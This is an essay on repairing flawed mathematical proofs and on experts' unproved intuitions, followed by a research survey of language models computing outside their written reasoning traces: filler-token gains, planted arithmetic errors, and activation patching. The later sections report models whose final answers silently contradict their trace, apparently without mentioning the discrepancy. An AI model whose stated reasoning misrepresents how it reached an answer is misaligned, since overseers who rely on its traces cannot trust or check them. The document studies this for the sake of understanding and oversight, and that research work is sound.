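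One of his examples is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture states that a finite three-dimensional space without an edge is topologically the same as the three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Perelman's papers sketched a proof, and several groups of mathematicians spent years working out the details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but Perelman's own methods were enough to correct them. Mathematicians credit Perelman with the proof, though he built on Richard Hamilton's work.

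Jordan's proof is another of D'Alessandro's examples, but a less convincing one. If the missing details are as routine as Hales thinks, the proof was never broken in D'Alessandro's sense.

D'Alessandro finds further support in how journals check papers. In one survey, about half of the editors said referees should check some of a paper's arguments in detail but not necessarily all. In another study, seven mathematicians said that when refereeing, they typically compare each intermediate result with what they already know, then read line by line only where something looks surprising.

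He also thinks this policy is sensible. Leading journals already take more than a year and a half to accept a typical paper, and stricter checking would slow them further. Other mathematicians will rework an important proof anyway, and an error in an unimportant one does little harm. He assumes that false published results are rare, but in the sample of Bergman's reviews, 11 of the 84 papers had incorrect results. Some of those results may have needed only an extra condition.

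An acceptable proof needs a clear and workable plan, a property D'Alessandro calls being *corrigible*. Being easy to repair isn't enough. He imagines Alice, a poorly prepared student who half remembers a textbook proof and writes a few confused lines that resemble it. Any calculus teacher could correct them without new mathematics, but Alice has not proved the theorem. The distinction matters for judging competence, because the teacher would supply nearly all the understanding in the repaired proof.

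### Why repairs often succeed

The mathematician David Bessis is struck by how closely a repaired proof or theorem usually resembles the original. If mathematics were only the manipulation of symbols by fixed rules, he argues, a broken proof would give no reason to expect that a similar one works. He explains the resemblance by saying that mathematicians reason about concepts. They picture the subject and describe it step by step, and the picture may be right even where the description is wrong.

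Bessis applies this to theorems as well as proofs. In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem in abstract algebra that was false as stated. Amnon Neeman found a counterexample about 40 years later, and Roos then showed that an extra condition makes the theorem true. The error did little damage in practice, even though any statement follows from a contradiction and a false theorem could therefore have ruined everything built on it.

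There are simpler explanations for why a flawed proof might be repairable. If one step of a six-step argument fails, the other five may still be good. Suppose, unrealistically, that each step is independent and has a 90% chance of holding. The whole argument then has only a 53% chance of holding (0.9⁶), but if just one step fails, a replacement for it has a 90% chance. True statements also tend to have many proofs, so there may be an easy way around the gap.

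The 40 years may also show less than Bessis thinks. The error probably survived because people used the theorem only where it is true, since using it elsewhere would soon have led to a contradiction. Bessis replies that this needs explaining, because mathematicians kept to the meaningful cases without knowing that a condition was missing. But they may have had no reason to study the strange cases. The resemblance between a broken proof and its repair is better evidence for his view, since it shows that the author's plan worked.

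### Judging a proof before anyone has repaired it

Historians know whether these proofs were repaired, but the people who first find an error have to predict whether someone can fix it. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) describes several cases in which experts had good reason to expect a repair.

The average gap between primes grows as the numbers get larger. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced a theorem that, for any fraction of this average, however small, some gaps are smaller still. Their preprint only sketched the proofs of some technical lemmas, but experts believed the lemmas because they resembled known results. When Granville and Kannan Soundararajan asked about two of them, Goldston and Yıldırım replied that they were having trouble with one but expected to resolve it soon.

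Granville and Soundararajan meanwhile developed the method further and deduced that infinitely many gaps between primes are 16 or less. They became suspicious because this was so close to the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many gaps are exactly 2. They traced their argument back to the difficult lemma and found a counterexample to it. Goldston and Yıldırım later proved their theorem with János Pintz, using a corrected version of the method that kept much of the original plan.

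Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, but one part of it failed. He kept his overall plan, and he and Richard Taylor found a way around the problem, but Granville notes that the repair required a deeper understanding than the original argument.

The outcome was worse for Daniel Biss, who published in leading journals in the early 2000s. One of his papers, in the *Annals of Mathematics*, depended on a false proposition. Nikolai Mnev told Biss privately and waited four years for a correction or retraction before making the error public. Biss and colleagues had hoped to repair the proof, but the error invalidated the paper's main result.

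In all three cases, experts found the overall plan plausible and the problem seemed confined to one place. A reader who judged all three proofs repairable at that stage would have been wrong about Biss's. Even for the other two, it would have been hard to predict how much new mathematics the repair would need. D'Alessandro concedes that "significant new mathematics" has no sharp boundary, although he thinks mathematicians mostly agree on how to apply the term. They may agree partly because they usually judge after seeing the repair.

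An expert's belief that a proof can be repaired is therefore only weak evidence for the theorem until someone writes the repair. The evidence is stronger if the rest of the argument has survived close checking, and weaker if the doubtful step leads to surprisingly strong results, as Goldston and Yıldırım's lemma did.

### Slips and failed ideas in models' arguments

For a short argument, one can often tell a slip from a failed idea by replacing the false statement with the true one and checking whether the rest still works. Suppose a model proves that the sum of two odd numbers is even by writing

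(2j + 1) + (2k + 1) = 2j + 2k + 1 = 2(j + k + 1)

The middle expression should end in 2 instead of 1. With that change, the line is a complete proof. But if the model had reasoned that 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16, so the sum of any two odd numbers is even, correcting symbols would not help. Each sum is right, but two examples can't establish a claim about all odd numbers.

Kempe's error was a failed idea by this test, because the corrected statement, that the second swap is safe unless the first has opened the ring, no longer implies that green is free. The small model that calculated 15% of 80 by writing 80 × 0.2 = 12 seems to have made a slip, because changing 0.2 to 0.15 corrects the whole line. It may have used the right number internally without writing it down.

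The test is less useful when nothing else depends on the corrected statement. In the violin answer, replacing "amplitude" with "resonance frequency" produces a true sentence, but the model wrote no later steps to show whether it understood why the frequency falls. A slip in the middle of a long derivation is easier to recognize because the later steps show which version the author used.

A model's proof can be easy to repair without having a sound plan, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Putnam solution shows. A short divisibility argument completes the proof using only standard methods, but it uses almost nothing Claude wrote about the cases from n = 2 upward. The person making the repair supplies the main idea, like the teacher who corrects Alice's proof. The grading scheme for DeepSeekMath-V2 reflects the difference between being repairable and having a sound plan by giving partial credit only to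 proofs whose overall logic is sound.

Repairs to AI-written research proofs need the same scrutiny. The 14 repairs made within days of OpenAI's October 2026 release probably relied on existing methods, but the number alone doesn't show whether each repair corrected a constant, added an assumption or replaced the central argument.

A quick repair by a human expert usually means that most of the original argument was usable, because a new proof would take much longer. This inference is weaker when a model does the repair, since a strong model may write a new proof just as quickly. The agents that formalized the classification of finite simple groups replaced a faulty published argument with a different one. Their success confirmed the theorem but was no evidence that the faulty argument had been nearly right. To judge the original argument, an overseer has to compare it with the repaired version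 and see which steps remain.

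## Mathematicians who knew more than they proved

Some mathematicians have been right much more often than their written proofs can explain, probably because they relied on tacit reasoning that the proofs leave out. Letters, notebooks and later recollections sometimes show what that reasoning was, and they also record when it failed.

### Euler's sum

In 1650 Pietro Mengoli asked for the exact value of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, the sum of 1/n² over all positive whole numbers n. This became known as the Basel problem. Leonhard Euler answered it in 1735 by treating the sine function as if it were a polynomial.

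A polynomial that equals 1 at x = 0 is a product of factors (1 − x/r), one for each root r. The function sin x / x also equals 1 at 0, and its roots are ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. Euler assumed that the rule still works with infinitely many roots. The factors for π and −π multiply to 1 − x²/π², so

sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying this out gives an x² term with the coefficient −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). But mathematicians already had a series for the same function:

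sin x / x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …

The two coefficients of x² must be equal, and therefore

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6

As *Series for even powers of Pi by generalization Euler's method* (2024) explains, Euler concluded that the product and the series were the same function because they had the same roots and the same value at 0. That does not follow. The function eˣ equals 1 at 0 and has no roots, so eˣ · sin x / x also has the same roots and the same value at 0. Its series is different:

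eˣ · sin x / x = 1 + x + x²/3 + …

Euler's reasoning would now give −π²/3 for the sum, which is absurd because all the terms are positive. Other functions give wrong answers that look reasonable. If we multiply by e^(−x²) instead, the coefficient of x² becomes −7/6 and the sum becomes 7π²/6, or about 11.5. Euler's argument gives no reason to use sin x / x rather than this function.

Other mathematicians noticed a gap in Euler's argument. According to *New Proofs of the Basel Problem using Stochastic Processes* (2021), Daniel Bernoulli did not doubt the result but had two concerns about the argument. *Euler and the Gammafunction* (2019) reports that the main criticism was that Euler had not ruled out complex roots of the sine. The sine has none, but proving this would not have been enough, because eˣ has no complex roots either.

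Euler had good reasons, independent of the derivation, to trust his result. Adding up the terms directly is slow, since the total is still about 0.001 too small after a thousand of them. But a few years earlier he had found a faster method and calculated the sum as 1.644934, which agrees with π²/6 to six decimal places. The wrong value of 11.5 would have failed this test.

His method also reproduced results that others had found in different ways. With x = π/2, the product for the sine becomes a formula for π that John Wallis had published in the 1650s, as *Interpreting the infinitesimal mathematics of Leibniz and Euler* (2016) notes. Euler also applied the method to 1 − sin x. This function has roots at π/2, −3π/2, 5π/2 and so on, and each counts twice because the curve touches zero there without crossing it. Comparing the x terms gives

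1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4

which is a series that Leibniz had already found. The numerical check supported one answer, while the agreement with Wallis and Leibniz supported the method itself.

Euler's flawed argument produced the formula, but his checks made him reliable. He was like the pupil who cancels matching digits in a fraction and then multiplies to see whether the result is right.

Euler published a better argument in 1743. He replaced the sine with

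[(1 + ix/n)ⁿ − (1 − ix/n)ⁿ] / 2i

For odd n this is a polynomial of degree n with n real roots, n·tan(kπ/n), so it cannot have an extra factor such as eˣ. As n grows, the roots approach the multiples of π and the polynomial approaches the sine. Euler simply took n to be infinite, and Karl Weierstrass justified the product about a century later. *Eulers Horizonte* (2025), a German study of his working methods, discusses another correct result that Euler derived wrongly.

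### Ramanujan's formulas and his primes

In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy about 120 results with almost no proofs. Hardy already knew some of them and could prove others with effort, but he could not work out how to prove a few of the formulas. He later wrote that these had to be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. His argument is sensible, since a guess is very unlikely to produce a long and exact formula.

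In his 1921 obituary of Ramanujan, Hardy wrote that Ramanujan had reached his results by "mingled argument, intuition, and induction" and could not explain the process coherently. Some of the missing reasoning may have been ordinary. Ramanujan usually worked on a slate, because paper was expensive, and copied only the results into his notebooks. Bruce Berndt, who edited the notebooks, counted more than 3,000 results in them and found very few serious errors.

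Ramanujan's record on prime numbers was much worse. He told Hardy that he had a formula for the number of primes up to x, and that its error would stay small however large x became. The formula gives the same values as one Bernhard Riemann found in the 19th century.

| x | Primes up to x | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| **One thousand** | 168 | 0 |
| **One million** | 78,498 | 29 too many |
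| **One billion** | 50,847,534 | 79 too few |
| **Ten billion** | 455,052,511 | 1,828 too few |

The formula's error is extremely small relative to the number of primes, but the claim about that error is false. A theorem that John Littlewood proved in 1914 implies that the error eventually exceeds any limit.

Hardy traced the mistake to Ramanujan's ignorance of complex analysis. The primes are closely connected with the zeta function, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, whose value at s = 2 is Euler's sum. When extended to complex values of s, this function has infinitely many complex zeros. Each zero adds a wave to the number of primes up to x, and the waves grow with x. Hardy wrote that Ramanujan's theory described what would happen if the zeta function had no complex zeros.

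Euler had also ignored the possibility of complex roots, but the sine happens to have none. Ramanujan could hardly have found the error in his formula by checking small numbers, because the waves are still tiny there. Numerical checks had worked well for both men, but checking a few million cases cannot prove a claim about what happens as x grows without limit.

### Lefschetz's reputation

People told a similar story about the American topologist Solomon Lefschetz. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes Gian-Carlo Rota, who reported a saying that Lefschetz had "never given a completely correct proof, but had never made a wrong guess". In another version, on the page *Teoremas de Lefschetz* from Mexico's national university, UNAM, he never stated an incorrect theorem. That would be a much weaker achievement, because a mathematician could make many wrong guesses and still never state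 an incorrect theorem by testing every guess before publishing.

The hard Lefschetz theorem is a good test of the legend. It concerns smooth shapes defined by polynomial equations in complex projective space. A shape of complex dimension n has 2n ordinary dimensions. It may have holes of various dimensions, which topologists detect with cycles (closed loops, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts). Slicing a cycle with a hyperplane lowers its dimension by two, so k slices turn a cycle of dimension n + k into one of dimension n − k. The theorem states that this slicing matches the holes of the two dimensions exactly, apart from whole-number factors.

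Lefschetz published a proof in 1924. He moved a hyperplane through the shape and followed the cycles in the slice. Some cycles shrink to a point along the way, and others return unchanged. He needed to show that, apart from trivial cases, no cycle does both, but his argument for this was inadequate. William Hodge later proved the theorem with a new theory of harmonic integrals. His first proof of its main result was also faulty, and Hermann Weyl and Kunihiko Kodaira corrected it in the 1940s.

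The American mathematician Barry Mazur lists the theorem among true results with incorrect or incomplete proofs, in a letter that Mumford (1994) forwarded in *False theorems in print?*. Lefschetz was right about a deep theorem that he could not prove, and the repair needed significant new mathematics. This is evidence of insight, because the statement is precise and fails for many other kinds of space. But one theorem can't show that he was never wrong, and people were more likely to repeat the saying if they remembered his successes.

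His manner may explain part of his reputation. The UNAM page describes his contempt for rigorous proofs of points he considered obvious, and he once dismissed a clever new proof of one of his theorems as "baby stuff". Someone with this attitude will leave out some steps he could have supplied and some he couldn't, and readers of the published proof can't easily tell which are which.

### The Italian geometers

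From about 1860 to 1960, the Italian school of algebraic geometry studied the curves, surfaces and higher-dimensional shapes that polynomial equations define. Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques led the work on its greatest achievement, a classification of algebraic surfaces. In *The Foundation of Algebraic Geometry from Severi to André Weil*, van der Waerden calls the school's work an "admirable structure" on a shaky logical foundation. The classification has lasted, although later mathematicians had to rebuild many of the proofs.

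Castelnuovo described in 1928 how he and Enriques worked, in a passage translated in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022). They imagined many example surfaces and sorted them into two "display cases", one for surfaces that behaved much like curves and the other for the exceptions. Studying the examples suggested properties that all surfaces should have. They then constructed new examples to test each property, and looked for a proof only if it passed.

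Enriques also relied on what he called "seeing". His student Fabio Conforto once told him that he could not see the truth of a statement that both of them had failed to prove. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a windowsill and replied that Conforto might as well say he could not see the dog. Anyone could have checked whether the dog was there, but nobody else could check what Enriques saw in the mathematics. De Toffoli and Fontanari argue that the school declined largely because its members could not share their insights in a form that others could check.

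The Fundamental Theorem of Algebraic Surfaces tested their intuition for decades. It concerns how a curve on a surface can move. Some movements come from varying the coefficients of an equation. According to the theorem, there are exactly q other independent directions, where q is a number geometers can calculate from the surface. Enriques published a proof in 1904, and Francesco Severi published another in 1905. Other mathematicians accepted the proofs for about 15 years, until Severi pointed out that both relied on the same unjustified assumption, as De Toffoli and Fontanari (2023) recount in *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*.

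Enriques had found the right number of infinitely small movements but had not shown that each continued into a real movement, which does not always happen. For example, if we ignore the squares of infinitely small quantities, then an infinitely small x satisfies the equation x² = 0, but the only actual solution is 0.

Henri Poincaré proved the theorem in 1910 with methods from analysis. The Italians kept trying to prove it in their own geometric language. Beniamino Segre published another wrong proof in 1938, and Enriques and Severi each published one in 1942. David Mumford gave a complete algebraic proof in the 1960s, using new theory by Alexander Grothendieck.

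Mumford later decided that Enriques had come closer to a proof than Mumford had thought. In *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest* (Mumford, 2011), he credits Enriques with "a nearly complete geometric proof", based on infinitely small movements of higher order. Grothendieck used the same idea decades later. Enriques could not define these movements precisely, and Mumford compares Enriques's rigor to Leibniz's in calculus. Enriques called the argument fully rigorous, while Castelnuovo wrote that it had many gaps.

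Mumford's judgment is good evidence that Enriques had the right idea, but Mumford already knew how to fill the gaps, as modern readers of Jordan's proof do. Believing the theorem after 1910 took no insight, because Poincaré had proved it. Only the claims of 1904 and 1905 show that the two Italians could recognize that the theorem was true before anyone had proved it.

### Severi's false claims

Severi began as a careful and brilliant mathematician. In 1912 he took what van der Waerden calls a first step toward a firm foundation for algebraic geometry. But *Re: Errors in Mathematics* (Mumford, 1994), a mailing list message, describes Severi's books from the 1930s and 1940s as "full of garbage". By then other mathematicians no longer knew which Italian results had valid proofs.

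One of Severi's mistaken beliefs dates from his better years, and he presented it as a conjecture. In 1915 he asked whether a single formula with free parameters could produce almost every curve of a given genus. The genus is the number of holes in the surface that the curve's complex points form, so it is 0 for a sphere and 1 for a doughnut. Severi proved that such a formula exists for every genus up to 10 and conjectured the same for every higher genus.

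His proof represented each curve as a plane curve that crosses itself at points called nodes. The formula works if we can choose the positions of the nodes freely and still find a curve that has them. Requiring a node at a chosen point imposes three conditions on the coefficients of the curve's equation, so there must be more coefficients than conditions.

| Genus | Lowest possible degree | Coefficients | Nodes | Conditions |
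|---|---|---|---|---|
| **9** | 8 | 45 | 12 | 36 |
| **10** | 9 | 55 | 18 | 54 |
| **11** | 10 | 66 | 25 | 75 |

The argument barely works for genus 10 and fails for genus 11. A higher degree doesn't help, because the number of conditions grows faster than the number of coefficients. Farkas confirms in *The Geometry of the Moduli Space of Curves of Genus 23* that the argument cannot be extended.

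Mathematicians nevertheless widely believed the conjecture until the 1980s, when David Eisenbud, Joe Harris and Mumford showed that it is false for curves of every genus from 24 up. Farkas (2008), in *Birational aspects of the geometry of M_g*, calls it "maximally wrong" for these curves. The conjecture is true for genus 11 to 14, so proving a few more cases would only have strengthened the false belief. Italian standards of rigor can't be entirely to blame, because mathematicians with much stricter standards also found the conjecture plausible.

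A later mistake concerned sets of points. Geometers call two sets of n points equivalent if, roughly speaking, one can move to the other along a path given by rational functions. On a curve of genus g, n points can move in n independent directions. If n is large, n − g of these lead to equivalent sets, so g numbers are always enough to distinguish inequivalent sets. Severi thought it almost evident that some fixed number would also be enough on a surface.

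*Rational equivalence of 0-cycles on surfaces* (Mumford, 1969) showed that this is false for a large class of surfaces. A set of n points on a surface can move in 2n directions. For a typical set on one of these surfaces, at most n directions lead to equivalent sets, so at least n numbers are needed, and n can be as large as we like. Mumford proved this with a tool Severi had invented, and commented that here "the technique of the Italians was superior to their vaunted intuition". He added that it was often hard to tell which of Severi's results depended on the false assumption.

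Severi also claimed in 1946 that a surface of degree 6 has at most 52 nodes, points where the surface looks like the tip of a double cone. Wolf Barth found one with 65 nodes in 1996. This surprised geometers because Fabrizio Catanese and Giuseppe Ceresa had wrongly claimed about 15 years earlier that the maximum was 64, according to *Wolf Barth (1942–2016)* (2017). David Jaffe and Daniel Ruberman then proved that 65 is the maximum. A known example can refute a limit that is too low, but a limit can also be too low when no known example exceeds it.

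Some of Severi's faulty arguments had true conclusions. Mazur's list of true theorems with bad proofs includes one by Oscar Zariski about plane curves with nodes, which relied on Severi's work. So a reader could not safely accept or reject a result just because it came from Severi.

### Judgment and feedback

These cases suggest that trained judgment is reliable on the kinds of questions where it has had feedback. Euler could compare his formulas with numbers and known series, and Castelnuovo could test a property on new surfaces. Severi went wrong when he extended a pattern from curves to surfaces, or from low genus to high, where he had no similar way to check it.

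Severi also lost feedback from critics. Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo (2018), in *Francesco Severi*, say he became less rigorous and more confident after the First World War. He gained great power in Italian mathematics, and De Toffoli and Fontanari think this let him impose his results on colleagues. They contrast him with Enriques, who preferred concrete examples and complained that Severi had moved to a more general case instead of settling the easiest one. At the international congress of 1954, Pierre Samuel and André Weil interrupted Severi's talk so often that he could not finish it.

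Research on other kinds of expert supports this explanation. In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it needs an environment with regular patterns and a chance to learn them from feedback. They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. Poincaré had noticed that a false idea could come to him with the same feeling of certainty as a true one, and that he discovered the difference only when he tried to write the proof.

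Even Euler made this kind of mistake. He asked whether 36 officers, one of each of six ranks from each of six regiments, could stand in a square so that every row and column contained every rank and every regiment. He correctly believed that they could not. The puzzle is also impossible with two ranks and two regiments, and Euler conjectured that it is impossible with 10, 14, 18 and every later number in that sequence. Nobody in the 18th century could have searched the squares of size 10 by hand. By 1960 mathematicians had shown that the puzzle can be solved for 10 and every later number in the sequence.

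We can easily explain any mistake afterward by saying that the expert had left familiar territory, so the explanation is useful only if we can identify the boundary beforehand. We can for Severi, because simple counting shows that his argument stops at genus 10. For Ramanujan, the boundary was the largest number for which he could check the count of primes. The statements that Enriques could "see" are much harder to draw a boundary around, because he left no list of his failures.

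### Where the judgment might come from

The best-documented source of mathematical judgment is testing examples. Euler's calculations survive, and Castelnuovo described his tests in detail. Such testing explains how mathematicians can be confident of a statement before proving it, but not how they thought of a statement worth testing.

Unconscious work could explain some of those ideas. Poincaré recalled that, after weeks of effort, he had an important idea about a class of functions just as he stepped onto a bus. He thought his mind had been combining ideas without his knowledge, and that a sense of beauty let only the promising combinations reach his awareness. But he denied that unconscious work could produce the result of a long calculation, and he checked the idea properly when he got home. He was also recalling these events more than 20 years later. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod reviewed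 experiments in 2009 and concluded that a break often helps people solve a problem. But the break may help only because people forget a bad approach, so these experiments don't show that anyone reasons unconsciously.

The evidence for pattern recognition is stronger, though it comes mostly from outside mathematics. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds. A master could reconstruct it much better than a beginner if it came from a real game, but not if the pieces were placed at random. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* suggests that mathematical skill is more like skill at chess than like eyesight, contrary to Enriques's comparison with the dog. If so, a mathematician may recognize that a problem resembles earlier ones without being able to say how. But remembering chess positions is very different from judging an unproved theorem.

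Mathematicians may also have a taste for statements that are likely to be true, which helps them choose what to prove. Many describe such statements as beautiful or elegant. In a 2008 experiment, Rolf Reber and colleagues asked people to judge quickly whether sums made of dots were correct, and people were more willing to accept a sum if the dots formed a symmetrical pattern. The experiment does not show that this preference makes research mathematicians more accurate, and elegant statements can be false, as Severi's conjecture about curves was.

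The historical record rarely shows which of these processes was at work. Mazur describes a paper in which Ugo Morin claimed that every smooth cubic fourfold, a kind of geometric shape, has a particularly simple description. Mazur and Harris saw at once that the paper had to be wrong, and one of Harris's students found the error. Gino Fano had earlier cited the paper many times in an article, but only its correct parts. Fano may have sensed that something was wrong with the rest, or checked it and said nothing, or not needed it.

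## Computation in models that the trace does not show

Historians can seldom recover the reasoning that a mathematician left out of a proof. Researchers have better access to a model, because they can edit its trace, copy its internal states and run it again on the same question. Their experiments show that models compute things that never appear in the trace. It is harder to tell how much a particular right answer depends on this hidden computation.

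### How a model computes without writing

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer the token has a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, has 42 layers with 3,584 numbers in each state, or about 150,000 numbers per token. The text shows only which token the model picked.

A model can also use the hidden states of earlier tokens when it produces later ones, so it can pass information forward without writing it in the trace. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry a computation forward, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens read as English. The English meaning may be a poor guide to how the model uses the tokens.

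The number of layers in a model roughly limits how many dependent steps it can compute without writing anything down, because information within one pass moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Writing down a result gets around this limit, because the model then processes the new token starting from the first layer. A model may therefore do a short sum without writing out the steps but need to write out a long derivation.

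### Filler tokens

Researchers can test for hidden computation by giving a model extra tokens that carry no information. According to Quanta Magazine, a New York University team showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace. One member, William Merrill, concluded that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful". But the team's paper, *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, noted that the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from such tokens on common benchmarks, and it left open whether larger models would.

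Some later models answer more accurately when given filler tokens. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models available, answered fairly easy competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt included a string of numbers after the problem. The numbers were the same for every problem, so they could not have contained a hint. The gain hardly changed when the prompt described the numbers as a distraction, which makes it less likely that the model took them as a cue to try harder.

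Opus 4.5 solved 45% of these problems with no trace, which is at least as interesting as the gain. However, it may have remembered some of the answers.

A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggests that a model could do part of the calculation in the hidden states of the filler tokens, and the answer token could then use the results. Tokens cannot draw on anything that comes after them, so filler placed before the question should not help. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested this prediction on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and found that neither improved with filler before the question. With filler after the question, Kimi's accuracy on a task that involved adding two facts rose from 27.3% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek's rose from 21.1% to 24.1%.

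### Errors planted in a trace

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recover from arithmetic errors in their traces. The researchers used Qwen3-4B and three "R1 models", smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its full R1. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a trace and stopped just after a wrong calculation. The researchers put this text at the start of the model's trace and let the model continue. They then checked whether the trace's conclusion and the final answer were each correct.

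In one grade-school problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text gave the sum of 3 and 4 as 6. The largest R1 model continued from this error and concluded in its trace that Janet sells 10 eggs for $20. In its answer to the user, however, it added 3 and 4 to get 7 and correctly concluded that she sells 9 eggs for $18, without mentioning the discrepancy.

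On the grade-school problems, between 55% and 78% of the R1 models' responses reached the right answer without correcting the error in the trace. The models openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. On harder competition problems, 41% to 59% of their responses reached the right answer without correcting the error in the trace. Qwen3-4B openly corrected more of the errors, 42.7% on the grade-school problems and 81.9% on the harder ones.

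Phan and colleagues call the pattern *hidden self-correction* because they think the model detects the error and fixes it without saying so. The answer shows the corrected sum, though, and the text omits only why it differs from the trace's conclusion. The model may have detected the mistake, remembered the answer from training, or ignored the trace and solved the problem again.

### What the controls rule out

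The researchers ran several variants of the experiment to test these explanations. The table shows how often each model answered the grade-school problems correctly after an uncorrected trace.

| Condition | R1, 8 billion parameters | R1, 14 billion | R1, 32 billion | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original experiment** | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% | 20.1% |
| **New versions of the problems** | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% | 48.7% |
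| **Question hidden from the model** | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 12.1% |
| **Answer starts "Based on my thinking above"** | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% | 12.2% |
| **Trace ends right after the error** | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% |

Memorized answers cannot explain the result, because the R1 models also recovered about 70% of the time on new versions of the problems, whose answers they had never seen. GPT-5 wrote these versions by changing the names, numbers and setting of each problem. In one, Janet's eggs became Carlos's oranges and the answer changed from 18 to 16.

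The possibility that the models solved the problem again is harder to rule out. The R1 models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases when the question was hidden, so they must have used at least some of the trace. But the planted text usually repeats the facts needed for the faulty sum. The example includes the facts that Janet eats 3 eggs and uses 4 for muffins, so the model could add 3 and 4 again without detecting that the first total was wrong.

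The required opening words are a weaker control, since a model can write "Based on my thinking above" and then redo the whole calculation, as the 32-billion-parameter model did in the published example. On the harder problems, recovery rates under the two controls were still 33% to 46% and 32% to 36%.

The last row of the table also suggests that the models often redo the calculation. When the trace ended right after the error, Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 20.1% to 80.5%. The model had no further reasoning in which to correct the error, but it could still do the sum correctly while writing the answer.

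The best evidence for an internal check comes from changing the models' hidden states. Phan and colleagues computed the average difference between the states of models that had recovered from a planted error and those of models that had not encountered one. Adding this difference raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the grade-school problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. So these states influence recovery. But adding the difference mostly makes words such as "Wait", "Nope" and "however" more likely, which suggests a general tendency to reconsider. It doesn't show that the model had silently found the particular mistake.

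The experiment shows that a model can write a false step in its trace, build on it and still give a right answer for a good reason. A reader who looked only at the trace would wrongly conclude that the model could not do the sum. But the answer includes the working, so the experiment does not show that the model carried out a long derivation without writing it down.

### The models' own errors

Hidden self-correction almost disappeared when Phan and colleagues did not alter the traces. It occurred in 1.9% of the smallest R1 model's responses to the grade-school problems, and in 0.5% or less in every other case. Part of the drop occurred because wrong traces were also rarer without the alterations. But the smallest R1 model recovered from only about one in nine of its own wrong conclusions, and the other models recovered from a smaller share.

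A likely reason is that the planted mistakes were easy for the models to avoid. A model that can add 3 and 4 will usually get 7 the next time, but if it has misunderstood a problem, it will probably misunderstand it again when it writes the answer. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) supports this. Four small open models solved fewer than 40% of the problems they had got wrong, even when the researchers told them where the error was.

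How often a false step matters also depends on the task. Jia and Mu (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 2026) tested Gemma-2-9B on questions it had answered correctly. They changed one step in the trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The false step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on difficult reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on these sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, respectively.

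The kind of error could have skewed this comparison, because the researchers changed numbers in the mathematics problems but inserted false statements into the others. When they also inserted false statements into the mathematics problems, the model went wrong only 6.5% of the time. When they changed numbers in difficult arithmetic problems, it went wrong 64.5% of the time. So the difficulty of the task mattered much more than the kind of error.

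Jia and Mu report that the model silently bypassed 94.5% of the errors in grade-school mathematics, but this figure depends on what counts as silent. Across all the tasks, the share of recoveries that an AI judge labeled silent ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. The judge's instructions did not affect how often the final answer was wrong. Those error rates suggest that models rely more on the written steps for hard problems than for easy ones, where they can quickly redo the work.

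### Solutions recovered from hidden states

Phan and colleagues studied wrong traces that led to right answers. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) also studied traces that led to wrong answers, and asked whether the hidden states still contained what the model needed to solve the problem.

Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each of 1,319 grade-school problems twice. In the first run, the model reasoned step by step, and the researchers saved its hidden states. In the second, the prompt told it to give only the final number. At the last token of this prompt, the researchers replaced the hidden state at one layer with the state saved at the same layer for a single token from the first run. The model then continued normally. They repeated this *patching* for every token of the trace and about half the layers.

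| Share of problems | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with written reasoning** | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| **Right without it** | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| **At least one patch gave the right answer** | 99.5% | 99.7% |

In the bottom row, a problem counts as solved if any patch worked. Llama has 32 layers, so a trace of 150 tokens allows about 2,400 patches. If each had only a 1 in 500 chance of producing the right answer, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed on 99% of problems. Someone also has to know the right answer to pick out the successful patch.

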